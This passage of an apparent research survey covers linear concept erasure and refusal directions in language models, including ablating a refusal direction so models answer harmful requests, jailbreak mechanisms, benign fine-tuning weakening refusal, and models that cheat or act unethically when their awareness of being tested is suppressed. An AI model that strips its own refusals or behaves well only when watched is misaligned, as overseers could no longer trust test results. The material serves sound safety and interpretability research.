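Later layers can recreate a difference that the edit erased. Suppose the next layer calculates the absolute value of the second coordinate, as the two neurons above did, and adds it to the first coordinate. The harmful points become (2, 2) and (2, −2), and the harmless ones become (1, 1) and (1, −1). The averages differ again along (1, 0), the direction that the edit removed.

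Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, measured how well BERT recovers information after a linear edit. They used INLP to remove part-of-speech information at one layer, then trained new probes on the layers after it. Edits in the first seven layers lowered accuracy in later layers by only 6 to 13 percentage points. Edits in higher layers lowered it by 17 to 46 points, perhaps because fewer layers were left to restore the information. The pattern reversed when the researchers hid the word that BERT had to predict. Probes on all later layers then reached only 33% to 42% accuracy after an edit at the second layer. How well an erased property recovers thus depends on what other evidence about it is still available to the network.

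Belrose and colleagues address this with concept scrubbing, which applies LEACE to every layer in order, starting with the first. The order matters because each edit changes the activations that later layers receive. An edit fitted to layer 10's original activations may no longer make the averages equal after an edit to layer 9. Concept scrubbing therefore fits each layer's edit to the activations produced after all earlier layers have been edited.

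The LEACE paper uses its method to remove parts of speech from seven language models. Prediction error for the 7-billion-weight LLaMA rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while erasing random directions left it at 0.69. The choice of projection can matter a lot, since an orthogonal method that ignores correlations raised the error to 3.24, which is worse than the 2.90 achieved by predicting tokens from their frequency alone. But LEACE also pushed three of the four Pythia models past their frequency baseline of 2.66. Losing parts of speech should not make a model worse than a predictor that ignores context, so some of the damage in those models probably came from the edits themselves.

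Even scrubbing every layer removes only what is linearly readable at each one. In the example, it would delete the rewritten first coordinate, but the second coordinate would survive, and each later layer could compute its size again. Belrose and colleagues also suggest that a model trained under such edits might learn to store the property non-linearly.

### Correlated features

The edit can also remove more than the property, because harmful and harmless requests usually differ in other ways. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) proved in *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that a probe may use correlated features even when it doesn't need them. They assume that the property's own features classify every example correctly, and that the probe is the boundary with the widest possible margin, meaning the greatest distance to the nearest examples. If another feature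 agrees with the label on those nearest examples, tilting the boundary towards that feature widens the margin, so the probe will tilt even though it was already 100% accurate.

Removing such a probe's direction can mix the two kinds of feature or leave the intended one untouched, and after enough rounds INLP can destroy both. Kumar and colleagues tested this on classifiers they had trained not to use the property, so removing it should have changed nothing. On a synthetic task, INLP eventually reduced every classifier to guessing. The same happened on a test of whether one sentence contradicts another, whenever the property to be removed, the presence of negation words, was correlated with contradiction. Stopping early did not solve the problem. In one synthetic case, INLP had already made the classifier more dependent on the unwanted property by the time its accuracy began to fall.

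The difference in means has the same weakness, even though it involves no trained probe. Suppose the four original points have a third coordinate, which is 1 for chemistry questions and 0 for others, and only the two harmful requests are about chemistry. The difference in means is now (2, 0, 1). Projecting it out turns the harmful chemistry question (3, 2, 1) into (0.2, 2, −0.4), and the harmless non-chemistry question (1, 1, 0) into (0.2, 1, −0.4). Both now have a chemistry coordinate of −0.4. A new, harmless chemistry question at (1, 1, 1) ends up with +0.4, so the coordinate no longer measures chemistry.

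More careful fitting can't always avoid this, as He and colleagues proved. Suppose an edit made the harmful and harmless averages equal among chemistry questions, and also among all other questions. The overall difference between harmful and harmless requests would then be

β(m_chemistry − m_other),

where the m's are the average activations for the two topics, and β is the share of chemistry questions among harmful requests minus their share among harmless ones. If β is not zero, the overall averages can be equal only if the two topic averages are equal too, and then no linear probe can read the topic. An edit must therefore leave harm readable overall, leave it readable within topics, or give up the topic.

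### Two meanings of "removed"

The claim that a model's recognition of harm is linearly removable can mean that, after some linear edit, no linear probe can detect whether a request is harmful. It can also mean that the edited model behaves as if it had never recognised the harm. The theorem covers only the first meaning, and most tests of erasure check only that one too. *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain*, for example, measured how far LEACE lowers the accuracy of new probes, but did not generate any text with the edited activations.

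A property can still affect a model's predictions after a linear edit prevents a linear classifier from recovering it. Belrose and colleagues erased gender from BERT's representations of biographies, and logistic regression could then recover it no better than chance. A profession classifier still treated men and women differently. The typical gap between them in how often it identified their professions correctly fell from 0.198 to 0.084, but rose back to 0.158 when the researchers retrained the classifier on the erased representations. *Amnesic Probing* also found that the layers where probes read a property best were not always those where removing it did the most harm. When the target word was hidden, parts of speech became easy to read only towards the last layers, but removing them around the third layer was among the most damaging edits.

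Removing refusal in practice requires only the second kind of removal. Suppose two networks receive the four original points. The first refuses when the first coordinate is above 2, and the second refuses when the absolute value of the second coordinate is above 1.5. Before any edit, both refuse exactly the two harmful requests, and a probe on their activations finds the same direction, (1, 0). Projecting out that direction stops the first network from ever refusing, although harm can still be read from the second coordinate. The same edit does not change which requests the second network refuses.

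## Whether the model uses the direction

The main evidence for premise 2 is the study of refusal by Arditi and colleagues, who edited a direction and checked whether the model's answers changed. Others have since tried similar tests on harmful personas and on models' awareness of being tested, and their results are more mixed.

### The refusal experiment

The 13 chat models came from five families: Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama-2 and Llama-3. For each model, Arditi and colleagues recorded activations on 128 harmful instructions from publicly available safety datasets and 128 harmless ones from Alpaca. They computed the difference between the mean activations on the two sets at every layer, for each template token after the request. Llama-3 8B has 32 layers and five such tokens, which gives 160 candidate directions.

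They chose one candidate per model by its effect on another 32 harmful and 32 harmless instructions. Writing out full answers for every candidate would have taken too long, so they looked only at how each answer would begin. A chat model opens most of its refusals with the same one or two tokens, such as the "I" of "I cannot". If p is the total probability of those tokens, the refusal metric is

log(p / (1 − p)),

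which is 0 when the model is as likely to refuse as not. The winning direction was the one whose ablation lowered this metric most on harmful instructions. Adding it to harmless instructions also had to raise the metric above 0, and ablating it had to leave the model's predictions on them nearly unchanged. The last layers were off limits, because a direction there might simply stand for the word "I". Removing it would stop the model from writing that word and reveal nothing about how refusal comes about.

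The main tests used new instructions. In the first, the researchers ablated the chosen direction from every activation, at all layers and tokens, while each model responded to 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public benchmark. The unedited models refused nearly all of the requests, but the edited models refused far less often and gave unsafe answers. In the second test, the researchers added the difference in means, at the layer it came from, while the models responded to 100 harmless Alpaca instructions. The models refused those too. For example, when asked for three health benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B replied that the information could be dangerous because some poses strain the body.

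Adding the direction worked better in some models than in others. On the instructions used to select the direction, it raised the average refusal metric to 6.85 in Gemma 7B, which corresponds to a 99.9% chance of refusal, but only to 0.13 in Llama-3 70B, which corresponds to 53%.

Anyone who holds the weights can also make this ablation permanent, with the same result.

Both tests push the model into states it might never reach by itself, so a direction could have a large effect when forced but play little part in ordinary refusals. Arditi and colleagues examined this in a smaller experiment on Qwen 1.8B, using an adversarial suffix, a string of apparent nonsense that gets a model to comply with a harmful request. They ran 128 harmful requests with no suffix, with a random suffix and with the adversarial one. The last token's activation pointed strongly along the refusal direction with no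 suffix or a random one, but with the adversarial suffix it looked much like the activation on a harmless request. The eight attention heads that wrote most to the direction had also shifted their attention from the request to the adversarial suffix.

Nobody edited any activations in that experiment, so it suggests that the direction also matters in normal operation. But it covers only one suffix and one small model, and the suffix surely changed other things in the activations too.

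### Side effects and system prompts

The edit did little damage to general ability. On five standard benchmarks, which cover exam questions, school science, arithmetic word problems and common sense, the edited models lost less than 1% on average, and most differences were indistinguishable from noise. The main exception was Qwen 7B, whose score on the arithmetic problems fell from 48.1 to 41.8. Ablation disturbed the models less than addition did. When Arditi and colleagues measured how well Llama-3 8B predicted text it had written itself, ablation raised its average loss from 0.195 to 0.213, and addition raised it to 0.441.

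All 13 edited models scored lower on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat popular misconceptions, by 1.0 to 5.9 points. Its questions deal with conspiracies, stereotypes and misinformation, which are close to the subjects that models refuse to discuss. When asked, for example, why the government lies about UFOs being alien ships, the unedited Llama-3 8B disputed the premise, but the edited model offered reasons why a government might keep such a secret. In this case at least, the edit removed the model's correction of a false premise as well as its willingness to refuse.

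The study's results depend a good deal on the system prompt, though accounts of the study often leave this out. The researchers gave the edited models 159 harmful requests from HarmBench and used the benchmark's classifier to count harmful answers. The table shows the percentage of requests that got a harmful answer.

| Model | Unedited, default system prompt | Edited, default system prompt | Edited, no system prompt |
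|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 0.0 | 22.6 | 79.9 |
| Llama-2 13B | 0.5 | 6.9 | 61.0 |
| Llama-2 70B | 0.0 | 4.4 | 62.9 |
| Qwen 7B | 7.0 | 79.2 | 74.8 |
| Qwen 14B | 9.5 | 84.3 | 74.8 |
| Qwen 72B | 8.5 | 78.0 | 79.2 |

Llama-2's default system prompt tells the model at length to avoid harmful, unethical or illegal content, while Qwen's only tells it to be a helpful assistant. This wording explains only part of the difference, because giving Llama-2's prompt to the edited Qwen models lowered their rates only slightly, to 75.5% for the 7B model and 78.0% for the 14B one. Across 12 different prompts, the 7B Llama-2 model averaged 30.0% (standard deviation 23.3 points) and the 7B Qwen model averaged 76.7% (standard deviation 5.9 points). Llama-2 seems to follow system prompts more closely in general than Qwen does.

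The system prompt's effect is more useful as evidence about what the direction does than as a protection, since anyone with the weights can leave the prompt out. With its usual system prompt, the edited Llama-2 70B gave harmful answers to fewer than one in twenty requests, so something other than the refusal direction was still preventing them. The model may not have been refusing, though, because evasive or harmless answers also count as failures to comply.

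### What "necessary and sufficient" means

Arditi and colleagues call the direction necessary and sufficient for refusal. In an ablation study, "necessary" means that removing the direction stops the behaviour, and "sufficient" means that adding it produces the behaviour. Both claims are relative to a particular model, set of prompts and kind of edit. Sufficiency also depends on the rest of the network, since later layers still have to turn the direction into a sentence.

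"Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction" selected its direction because removing it suppressed refusal and adding it induced refusal, so the direction was likely to have the same effects on similar instructions. The final tests are still evidence that such a direction exists, because they used new instructions, and no selection procedure could have found a direction with these effects if none of the candidates had them. The paper describes itself as "more of an existence proof" than a careful account of how to find such directions. A difference in means taken at an arbitrary layer might have much weaker effects.

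It is also unclear whether the direction represents harm or refusal, because the two always went together in the data. The researchers had dropped harmful instructions that a model was inclined to answer and harmless ones that it was inclined to refuse. They acknowledge that the direction might represent "harm" or "danger", and later work separates recognising harm from refusing.

The study measured refusal in two ways. One was a search for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI" anywhere in the answer. The other used Llama Guard 2, a classifier from Meta, to label each answer safe or unsafe. Neither is reliable alone. The edited Llama-3 70B explained that the Earth is round when asked for proof that it is flat, and the phrase search counts that answer as a lost refusal. The edited Gemma 7B answered a request for a bomb tutorial with what was more or less a recipe for a bath bomb.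 The edited Qwen 72B began its answer to another request with a standard refusal, then gave the harmful outline anyway. Both measures changed after the edit, which rules out the simplest mistakes.

Even perfect measurements would not show that the direction is the only one that triggers refusal. Suppose a network refuses whenever either of two coordinates exceeds 0.4. Typical harmful requests have activation (1, 1) and harmless ones have (0, 0), so the difference in means is (1, 1). Projecting out this direction moves the harmful requests to (0, 0), and the network answers them. Adding the difference to a harmless request makes the network refuse. The direction passes both tests, although either coordinate alone can trigger refusal.

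The same projection moves an unusual harmful request that sets off only the first trigger from (1, 0) to (0.5, −0.5), and the network still refuses it. Adding (1, 0) alone to a harmless request would also cause a refusal. "A single direction" can therefore fit the test-set results even if it describes the mechanism poorly, and later studies did find several directions that control refusal.

Premise 2 therefore holds in a useful form for refusal, because each of the 13 models has at least one direction that strongly affects whether it refuses. Shah and colleagues saw no such effect from their 55 probe directions, perhaps because they used directions that classify prompts rather than ones chosen to change behaviour, or because they ablated them in only five layers instead of every layer.

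### Removing a harmful persona

Removing a direction can also make a model safer, if the direction contributes to harmful behaviour. In emergent misalignment, fine-tuning a chat model on 6,000 examples of insecure code can lead it to praise dictators and recommend crimes in conversations unrelated to code. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) describes earlier research that found similar misalignment directions in separately fine-tuned models and changed the models' behaviour by intervening on those directions. The paper's own experiments traced such directions to individual attention heads. Three of the five most important heads were the same in every fine-tuned model, and restoring the original model's contributions from the top five reduced misalignment more than restoring random heads did.

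*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports a larger set of removal experiments. Nadaf started with Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any harmful fine-tuning. The model read the same answers twice, once after a system prompt that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one that described the same speaker as carefully cautious. Because the wording of the answers was identical, differences in the activations should reflect the kind of person speaking, not what the person says. For each of four subjects, including code and sports, Nadaf summarised these differences with four perpendicular directions out of a possible 5,120. The four subspaces overlapped 657 times as much as random ones would.

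Ablating a subspace works like ablating a direction, but subtracts the component along each of its perpendicular directions in turn. Nadaf did this at two different times:

- During harmful fine-tuning, the ablation cut the share of misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0.0%. Removing a random subspace of the same size left it at 27.5%.
- In a model that had already gone through the fine-tuning, ablation while it answered removed only 36% of the misalignment, with a 95% confidence interval of 17% to 52%. The random subspace again made almost no difference.

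Only the second edit, like the one in the refusal experiment, was made to an already trained model, and its effect was much weaker. The persona subspace seems necessary for the misalignment to form, but only partly responsible for its expression afterwards. The fine-tuned model may also express the trait by other routes, or the ablation may be less effective at that stage, and the experiment doesn't show which.

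As more of the subspace was added to the original model, the share of misaligned answers rose steadily, up to 45.4%, while at least 98% of responses remained coherent. A random vector of the same length produced no misalignment. As with refusal, it was easier to show that the subspace can cause the behaviour than to find everything responsible for it.

The successful edit also stopped the model from learning what the fine-tuning was supposed to teach, which was to give bad advice on one subject. With the subspace ablated, its score on that task fell from 0.902 to 0. A model trained on harmless data under the same ablation learned its task perfectly, so the edit did not prevent learning in general. But Nadaf cautions that these scores use the same alignment ratings as the main result, so anything that makes the answers more aligned will automatically lower the score for giving bad advice.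 Giving bad advice on one subject may also just be a small part of the broader trait.

Editing weights worked less well than editing activations. When Nadaf blocked weight updates along the subspace during fine-tuning, 26.6% of answers were misaligned, against 26.7% without the block. Three attempts to edit the weights afterwards also failed. In one, Nadaf removed the subspace from weights that write to the residual stream. The dose needed to bring the misalignment back was the same as for an unedited model, and about 97% of the subspace had formed again inside the space the edit was supposed to clear. All three edits represented the subspace in the weights in the same way, so a different representation might have succeeded.

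The type of edit matters too. Unlike ablation, steering away from a direction v subtracts a fixed amount,

x′ = x − αv,

and can leave the component along v well below zero. Nadaf describes an experiment by Drake and Eberstadt on a model with 7 billion weights, where steering away from a persona direction during fine-tuning increased misalignment from 24% to 51%. They think that the training process compensated for the subtraction by pushing the other way. They made only one training run per condition, but the result is a good reason not to treat "suppressed the direction" as a single procedure.

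Rates of emergent misalignment also vary with how they are measured. According to Nadaf, the original experiments found that 20% of answers were misaligned on eight selected questions, but only 6% on a broader set of 48. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) adds that the rates depend on the judge and its thresholds, and can reflect a loss of ability as well as misalignment. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that a few good examples seemed to correct a misaligned model almost at once, but that this was mostly an artefact of the length of the training answers. It also reports only limited evidence for stable internal signatures of emergent misalignment.

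Nadaf's comparison between 0.0% and 27.5% is less likely than most to have these problems, since both figures come from the same questions and the same judge. But all the experiments used one model, so the persona subspace may not be as important in others.

### Suppressing awareness of being tested

Safety tests are less informative if a model behaves better because it has recognised a test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, November 2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on a task that it often cheated on. Adding one line saying that the task was part of a benchmark reduced cheating from 34% to 7%. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, whose cheating fell from 57% to 53%. These were quick experiments on a single artificial task, and peralice calls them very tentative.

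Auditors with access to a model's activations can also suppress its representation of being tested and see whether it still behaves well. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* (2025) reports an early attempt on a commercial model. The auditors tried 14 vectors. Four came from pairs of prompts, such as one introducing a fictional scenario and one introducing a real one. The other ten came from a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a very large collection. Templeton and colleagues had used the same method on Claude 3 Sonnet. Their largest collection had about 34 million directions, of which fewer than 300 were active at a typical token. Their reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variation in the activations, so a good deal of the model's activity could still lie outside the directions they found.

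Anthropic's auditors steered away from each vector while the model worked through 100 invented scenarios in which it could act unethically, such as by deleting incriminating files. Without steering, the model wrote in over 80% of cases that the scenario looked like a test, and it never took the unethical action. Suppressing any of the 14 vectors made such remarks less common. The rate of misaligned actions rose to 8–9% for the most effective vectors and was between 0% and 5% for most. Steering with ten random autoencoder features at the same strength produced no misaligned actions.

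The effect depended on the scenario. Suppression produced misaligned actions on one or a few of 50 prompts that gave the model an opportunity to sabotage research, and on none of a set about financial crime. Without suppression, the older Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in about 11% of the first scenarios and over 40% of the sabotage ones. Anthropic concluded that Sonnet 4.5's good behaviour depended partly on recognising tests but had also improved for other reasons. Suppression had a stronger effect on an earlier snapshot of Sonnet 4.5, which was less likely to mention being tested.

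As with refusal, there is some evidence that the features matter without steering. The auditors used 1,000 unedited responses from the earlier snapshot to check whether the features' activity predicted misbehaviour when the model had not mentioned a test. It predicted misbehaviour weakly, but better than chance.

Weak suppression had no effect and strong suppression made the model incoherent, so the auditors adjusted the strength by trial and error and discarded garbled responses. In one case, the edited model deleted the files without reasoning aloud about it, although it usually reasoned aloud when it misbehaved. Anthropic suggests that the model may have been taking whatever actions were available without considering the ethics, or that the edit may have damaged its reasoning. In longer simulated conversations, the extra misbehaviour was mostly compliance with harmful instructions, and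 the model did not start to pursue harmful goals unprompted.

### When one edit changes two things

Anthropic could not rule out that some of its vectors represented good behaviour as well as awareness of being tested. If they did, suppressing them would make a model behave worse even if its awareness did not affect its behaviour. Comparing with random vectors does not rule this out, because a random vector is unlikely to overlap with the model's representation of either.

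Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) measured such an overlap in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*. They studied QwQ-32B, an open-weight model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, and looked for neurons that behaved differently in sentences where the model mentioned being tested. They then held those neurons at their average activity from the other sentences. Before this intervention, QwQ-32B and three training stages of another model, OLMo 3, mentioned a test in 12.6% to 51.8% of responses. Holding 5,000 neurons in this way reduced the share to at most 1.4% and did not change accuracy on general benchmarks.

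The model also refused harmful requests less often. This may have been because it no longer wrote that it was being tested, and so had no such remark to act on. To check, Feng and colleagues took questions on which QwQ-32B mentioned no test either with or without the edit. Holding 30,000 neurons fixed still lowered refusals on these questions from 56.5% to 46.4%, while holding the same number of random neurons fixed lowered them only to 54.5%. Missing remarks could not explain the drop on these questions, since the unedited model had made none.

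They then repeated the edit without letting it affect the refusal direction. If Δ is the change that the edit makes to a layer's output, and r̂ is the refusal direction at that layer, they applied

Δ′ = Δ − r̂r̂ᵀΔ

instead. This is directional ablation applied to the edit itself, and it leaves the output's component along r̂ as it was. Mentions of testing stayed rare, but about half of the lost refusals came back. By their estimate, the refusal direction accounted for 48–57% of the drop and the missing remarks for at most 4–10%. The remaining 39–47% could have come from awareness that the model didn't put into words, or from some other internal change.

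The result supports premise 2 for refusal in a newer kind of model, because the two versions of the edit differ only along the refusal direction. It also makes audits harder to interpret, because if a model behaves worse after auditors suppress its awareness of being tested, they may have accidentally removed part of its refusal. Some of the misbehaviour in Sonnet 4.5 could have arisen this way, although that experiment mostly concerned the model's own actions rather than its answers to harmful requests.

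Awareness of testing may not be a single property either. In its reasoning, Qwen3-32B sometimes supposes that the user is testing its ability to follow instructions, and sometimes that the user is testing its boundaries (Zhuang and Aranguri, 2026, *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*). It complied with harmful requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often after the first kind of remark than after the second. Inserting such remarks at the start of its reasoning shifted compliance in the expected direction in 10 of 11 cases. An edit that halves the number of remarks about testing could therefore make the model more or less compliant, depending on which kind it mostly removes.

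Experiments on other models have had uneven results. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct along a direction that separates tests from real use. The model became worse at telling the two apart, and the share of HarmBench requests that got a harmful answer rose by 7.5 percentage points. Random vectors had neither effect. Steering along the direction also modestly reduced the model's accuracy on general tasks. The paper also reports a clear case of information that a probe can decode but the model does not use. When the researchers reworded a set of questions about whether the model was being tested, its answers became worse than chance, while a probe on its activations still had an AUROC of at least 0.98.

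*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that steering Llama 3.3 Nemotron 49B to suppress its awareness of tests barely changed its self-preservation score, while steering to increase that awareness lowered the score from 56.7% to 39.9%. The suppression result is less informative because the model's reasoning contained words about testing only 0.8% of the time before steering, which left little to suppress. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) used a model trained to produce a particular marker when it recognised a test. A sentence in the system prompt saying that the situation was not an evaluation nearly eliminated the marker, while steering with vectors was less effective.

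Auditors also can't assume that a model won't notice the edit. Fonseca Rivera (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, fine-tuned seven models to report when someone had added a vector to their activations. The best one detected 95.5% of the additions, named the concept behind 71.2% of them and raised no false alarms. The trained models were easier to steer than the originals, even though they could detect the vectors. Because they were trained for this task, the result shows that detection is possible but not that ordinary chat models do it.

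Developers' own reports leave it unclear how much awareness of being tested changes a model's behaviour. In 2026, Anthropic wrote that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations could largely distinguish tests from real use, but that this had only modestly affected its behaviour so far. For the later Claude Mythos 5.2, a judge model classified 43% of audit transcripts as showing that awareness of testing had shaped a concrete choice, up from 32–36% for three earlier models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that the model's system card gives almost no estimate of how large those changes in behaviour were, or whether they made the model look safer or less safe.

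## Recognising harm and refusing are separate steps

Ablating the refusal direction makes a model answer harmful requests. The edited model might no longer distinguish them from harmless ones, or it might still do so and answer anyway. Arditi and colleagues could not tell which, because harm and refusal always occurred together in their data. Later studies examined requests where only one of the two was present.

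### Two positions in the prompt

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared two token positions in a chat prompt, the last token of the user's request and the last token of the chat template, where the model computes the first word of its answer. Attention gives both positions access to the whole request. They made the comparison after noticing that chat models refuse far fewer harmful requests when the template tokens after the request are missing.

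They sorted plainly worded requests into four groups, according to whether each was harmful and whether the model refused it. Refused harmful requests and accepted harmless ones served as reference groups. The other two groups were the model's mistakes. For the activation x of a mistake, one of their measures was

s = cos(x, refused harmful) − cos(x, accepted harmless),

where cos is the cosine similarity between x and the reference group, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. A positive s means that x looks more like a refused harmful request.

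At the last token of the request, harmful requests that the model had mistakenly accepted were closer to the harmful group, and harmless requests that it had mistakenly refused were closer to the harmless group. At the end of the template, the mistakenly accepted requests instead resembled other accepted requests, and the mistakenly refused ones resembled other refused requests. Zhao and colleagues also checked the neighbouring tokens, but both kinds of mistake were grouped by harmfulness in every model only at the last token of the request.

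*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* acknowledges another explanation for the second pattern. The model might group requests by harmfulness at the end of the template too, but misjudge some of them. If it mistook a harmful request for a harmless one, it would group that request with the harmless ones and answer it. Clustering can't rule this out, so the researchers used steering next.

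### Steering along each direction

The harmfulness direction is the difference in means at the last token of the request, and the refusal direction comes from the end of the template. Zhao and colleagues found that the cosine similarity between them is only about 0.1 in Llama 2. Yet adding either one to the activations of harmless requests makes the model refuse.

We would expect this if refusal takes two steps. Suppose a model first computes a harm signal h, which is 1 for harmful requests and 0 for harmless ones. It then computes a refusal signal r = wh, with w = 1, and refuses when r is above 0.5. Raising h by 1 on a harmless request makes the model refuse, because r also rises to 1. Raising r by 1 also makes it refuse, but h stays at 0, so anything else that depends on h doesn't change.

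To tell the two directions apart, Zhao and colleagues needed a task where recognising harm does not call for words of refusal. Their "reply inversion" prompt described what a user wanted and asked whether it could cause harm. The model had to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. These are their examples:

| Request | No steering | Steering with the harmfulness direction | Adding the refusal direction |
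|---|---|---|---|
| Make a cake | No | Certainly (direction added) | No |
| Make a bomb | Certainly | No (direction subtracted) | No |

The harmfulness direction changed both answers as we would expect if the model's judgement of harm had changed. If the refusal direction also represented harm, adding it should have pushed both answers towards "Certainly". Instead, it made "No" more likely, even where that answer implied that making a bomb is harmless.

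The two directions clearly do different things, but the test is weaker evidence that the refusal direction does not change the model's judgement of harm. A direction that makes the word "No" more likely could hide a change in judgement, because both effects would appear in the same one-word answer.

A reader of the researchers' online summary raised a different objection. The earlier steering experiments had counted stock phrases such as "Sorry" as refusals, but this one counted the answer "No". The reader argued that answering "No" to a question is not declining to answer it, so the refusal direction had failed to produce a real refusal. This might undermine the claim that the direction controls refusal, although the test still separated the two directions. Zhao replied that the prompt had asked for one of two words, and that the name "refusal direction" describes what the direction does.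 Zhao thought its effect was shallow, in that it brings out words that express refusal and the context determines which ones. Without the instruction to choose between two words, a steered model might decline to answer or still say something like "No". Zhao left open whether models have any concept of declining beyond the words they use for it.

The same two signals help explain jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get a harmful request past a model's refusal. Zhao and colleagues found that jailbreaks generally lowered the refusal signal, while some left the harmfulness signal high. But recognition can also fail. According to *HARC* (2026), some classes of attack suppress the harmfulness direction and others suppress the refusal direction, in both cases before the model begins its response.

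Because the harmfulness signal often survives, Zhao and colleagues used it to build a detector called Latent Guard, which classifies a request by whether the model's activation at the request's last token is closer to those of harmful or harmless requests. On jailbreaks that use persuasion, it was 75% accurate with Qwen2, against 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate safety classifier. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026) tested both on direct requests with no jailbreak. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of harmless requests, Latent Guard caught 57.6% of the harmful ones and Llama Guard 3 caught 93.2%.

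### What 138 fine-tuned models lost

Fine-tuning can weaken refusal even when the training data are harmless, so researchers can measure what the model loses. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, made 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models with 8 to 32 billion weights. They used three datasets of general or coding instructions, one of school arithmetic and one of medical exam questions. They made 120 of the versions with LoRA, which trains only small matrices added to the original weights, and the other 18 by training all the weights.

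In 84 of the 138 versions, the share of harmful requests that the model complied with rose by at least 10 percentage points. The instruction datasets caused most of the increase in compliance. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, refused to explain how to rob a bank both before fine-tuning and after fine-tuning on arithmetic, but began to answer after fine-tuning on everyday instructions.

For each original model, the researchers trained harmfulness probes at both positions, then applied them unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. This tests whether harmfulness can still be read from the activations in the same way as before, whereas newly trained probes would only test whether the activations still contain that information somewhere.

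They measured how far apart a probe's scores for the two classes lie:

d′ = (average harmful score − average harmless score) / standard deviation,

where the standard deviation pools the spread within each class. Retention is d′ in the fine-tuned model divided by d′ in the original, so a retention of 1 means that the frozen probe separates the classes as well as it did before. AUROC would miss much of the change. If two bell curves start 8 standard deviations apart and retention is 0.38, they end up about 3 apart, and the AUROC is still roughly 0.98.

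At the last token of the request, every fine-tuned model had an AUROC of at least 0.9987 and a retention between 0.97 and 1.13. These models included a version of Ministral-8B that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests. At the end of the template, median retention was 0.87 where refusal had held up and 0.38 where it had weakened. The table gives median retention for the main probes and several checks.

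| Readout | Request, refusal weakened | Request, refusal kept | Template, refusal weakened | Template, refusal kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen linear probe | 1.03 | 1.01 | 0.38 | 0.87 |
| Newly trained linear probe | 1.03 | 1.02 | 0.67 | 0.95 |
| Frozen non-linear probe | 1.02 | 1.01 | 0.51 | 0.90 |
| Frozen probe, XSTest prompts | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| Frozen probe, unseen sources | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
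| Frozen probe for request length | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.72 |

The loss at the end of the template occurred because the scores of harmful requests moved towards the harmless side, while those of harmless requests did not change. With the original threshold, the probe missed a median of 39% of harmful requests at the end of the template, compared with at most 3% at the last token of the request. It still ranked harmful requests above harmless ones, with an AUROC of at least 0.981. New probes recovered only part of the lost separation, so fine-tuning had both rearranged the information and reduced it.

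The last row of the table is a control. Fine-tuning trains a model to begin its answers differently, and the model computes the first word of an answer at the end of the template, so any probe there might lose separation. To measure this effect, Cao and colleagues trained a probe to predict whether a request was longer than the median for its class, a property unrelated to harm. This length probe lost separation in every fine-tuned model. The harmfulness probe lost less than the length probe where refusal had held up, but much more where refusal had weakened. In all eight models, every version with weakened refusal had lower harmfulness retention than every version without. Retention for the length probe separated the two groups completely in only two models.

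Across all 138 versions, larger rises in harmful compliance tended to go with lower retention at the end of the template (rank correlation −0.87). At the last token of the request, the correlation was 0.16. However, a given retention does not correspond to a fixed compliance rate. Versions of Qwen3-32B with weakened refusal retained 0.57 to 0.76, while some versions of Gemma retained less than that even though their compliance had risen by at most 8 points.

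Individual requests follow the same pattern. On a scale where the original model's harmless requests average 0 and its harmful ones average 1, the requests a fine-tuned model complied with had a median of 0.39 at the end of the template, compared with 0.62 for those it still refused. At the last token of the request, those it complied with were still at 0.95. In one exception, a request about growing antibiotic-resistant bacteria fell from 0.97 to 0.30, but the model still declined it with a warning.

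Part of the correlation may arise because the probe at the end of the template measures something close to refusal. In the original models, it flagged 47% to 83% of the harmless but alarming prompts in OR-Bench, which chat models tend to refuse, while the probe at the last token of the request flagged only 1% to 6%. A measure of how inclined a model is to refuse should fall when the model refuses less. It is more surprising that the reading from the probe at the request hardly changed.

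That reading is less reliable than 0.9987 suggests. The harmful and harmless requests came from different datasets. Most of the harmful ones came from AdvBench, and Llorente-Saguer found that every request in AdvBench ended in a full stop, while those in Alpaca almost never did. On requests from sources the probes had not seen, AUROC against ordinary requests was between 0.83 and 0.96 even before fine-tuning, and retention at the request fell to a median of 0.84 where refusal had weakened. The two positions still differ on this harder test, but some of the separation at the request is also lost.

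### After harmful training and after abliteration

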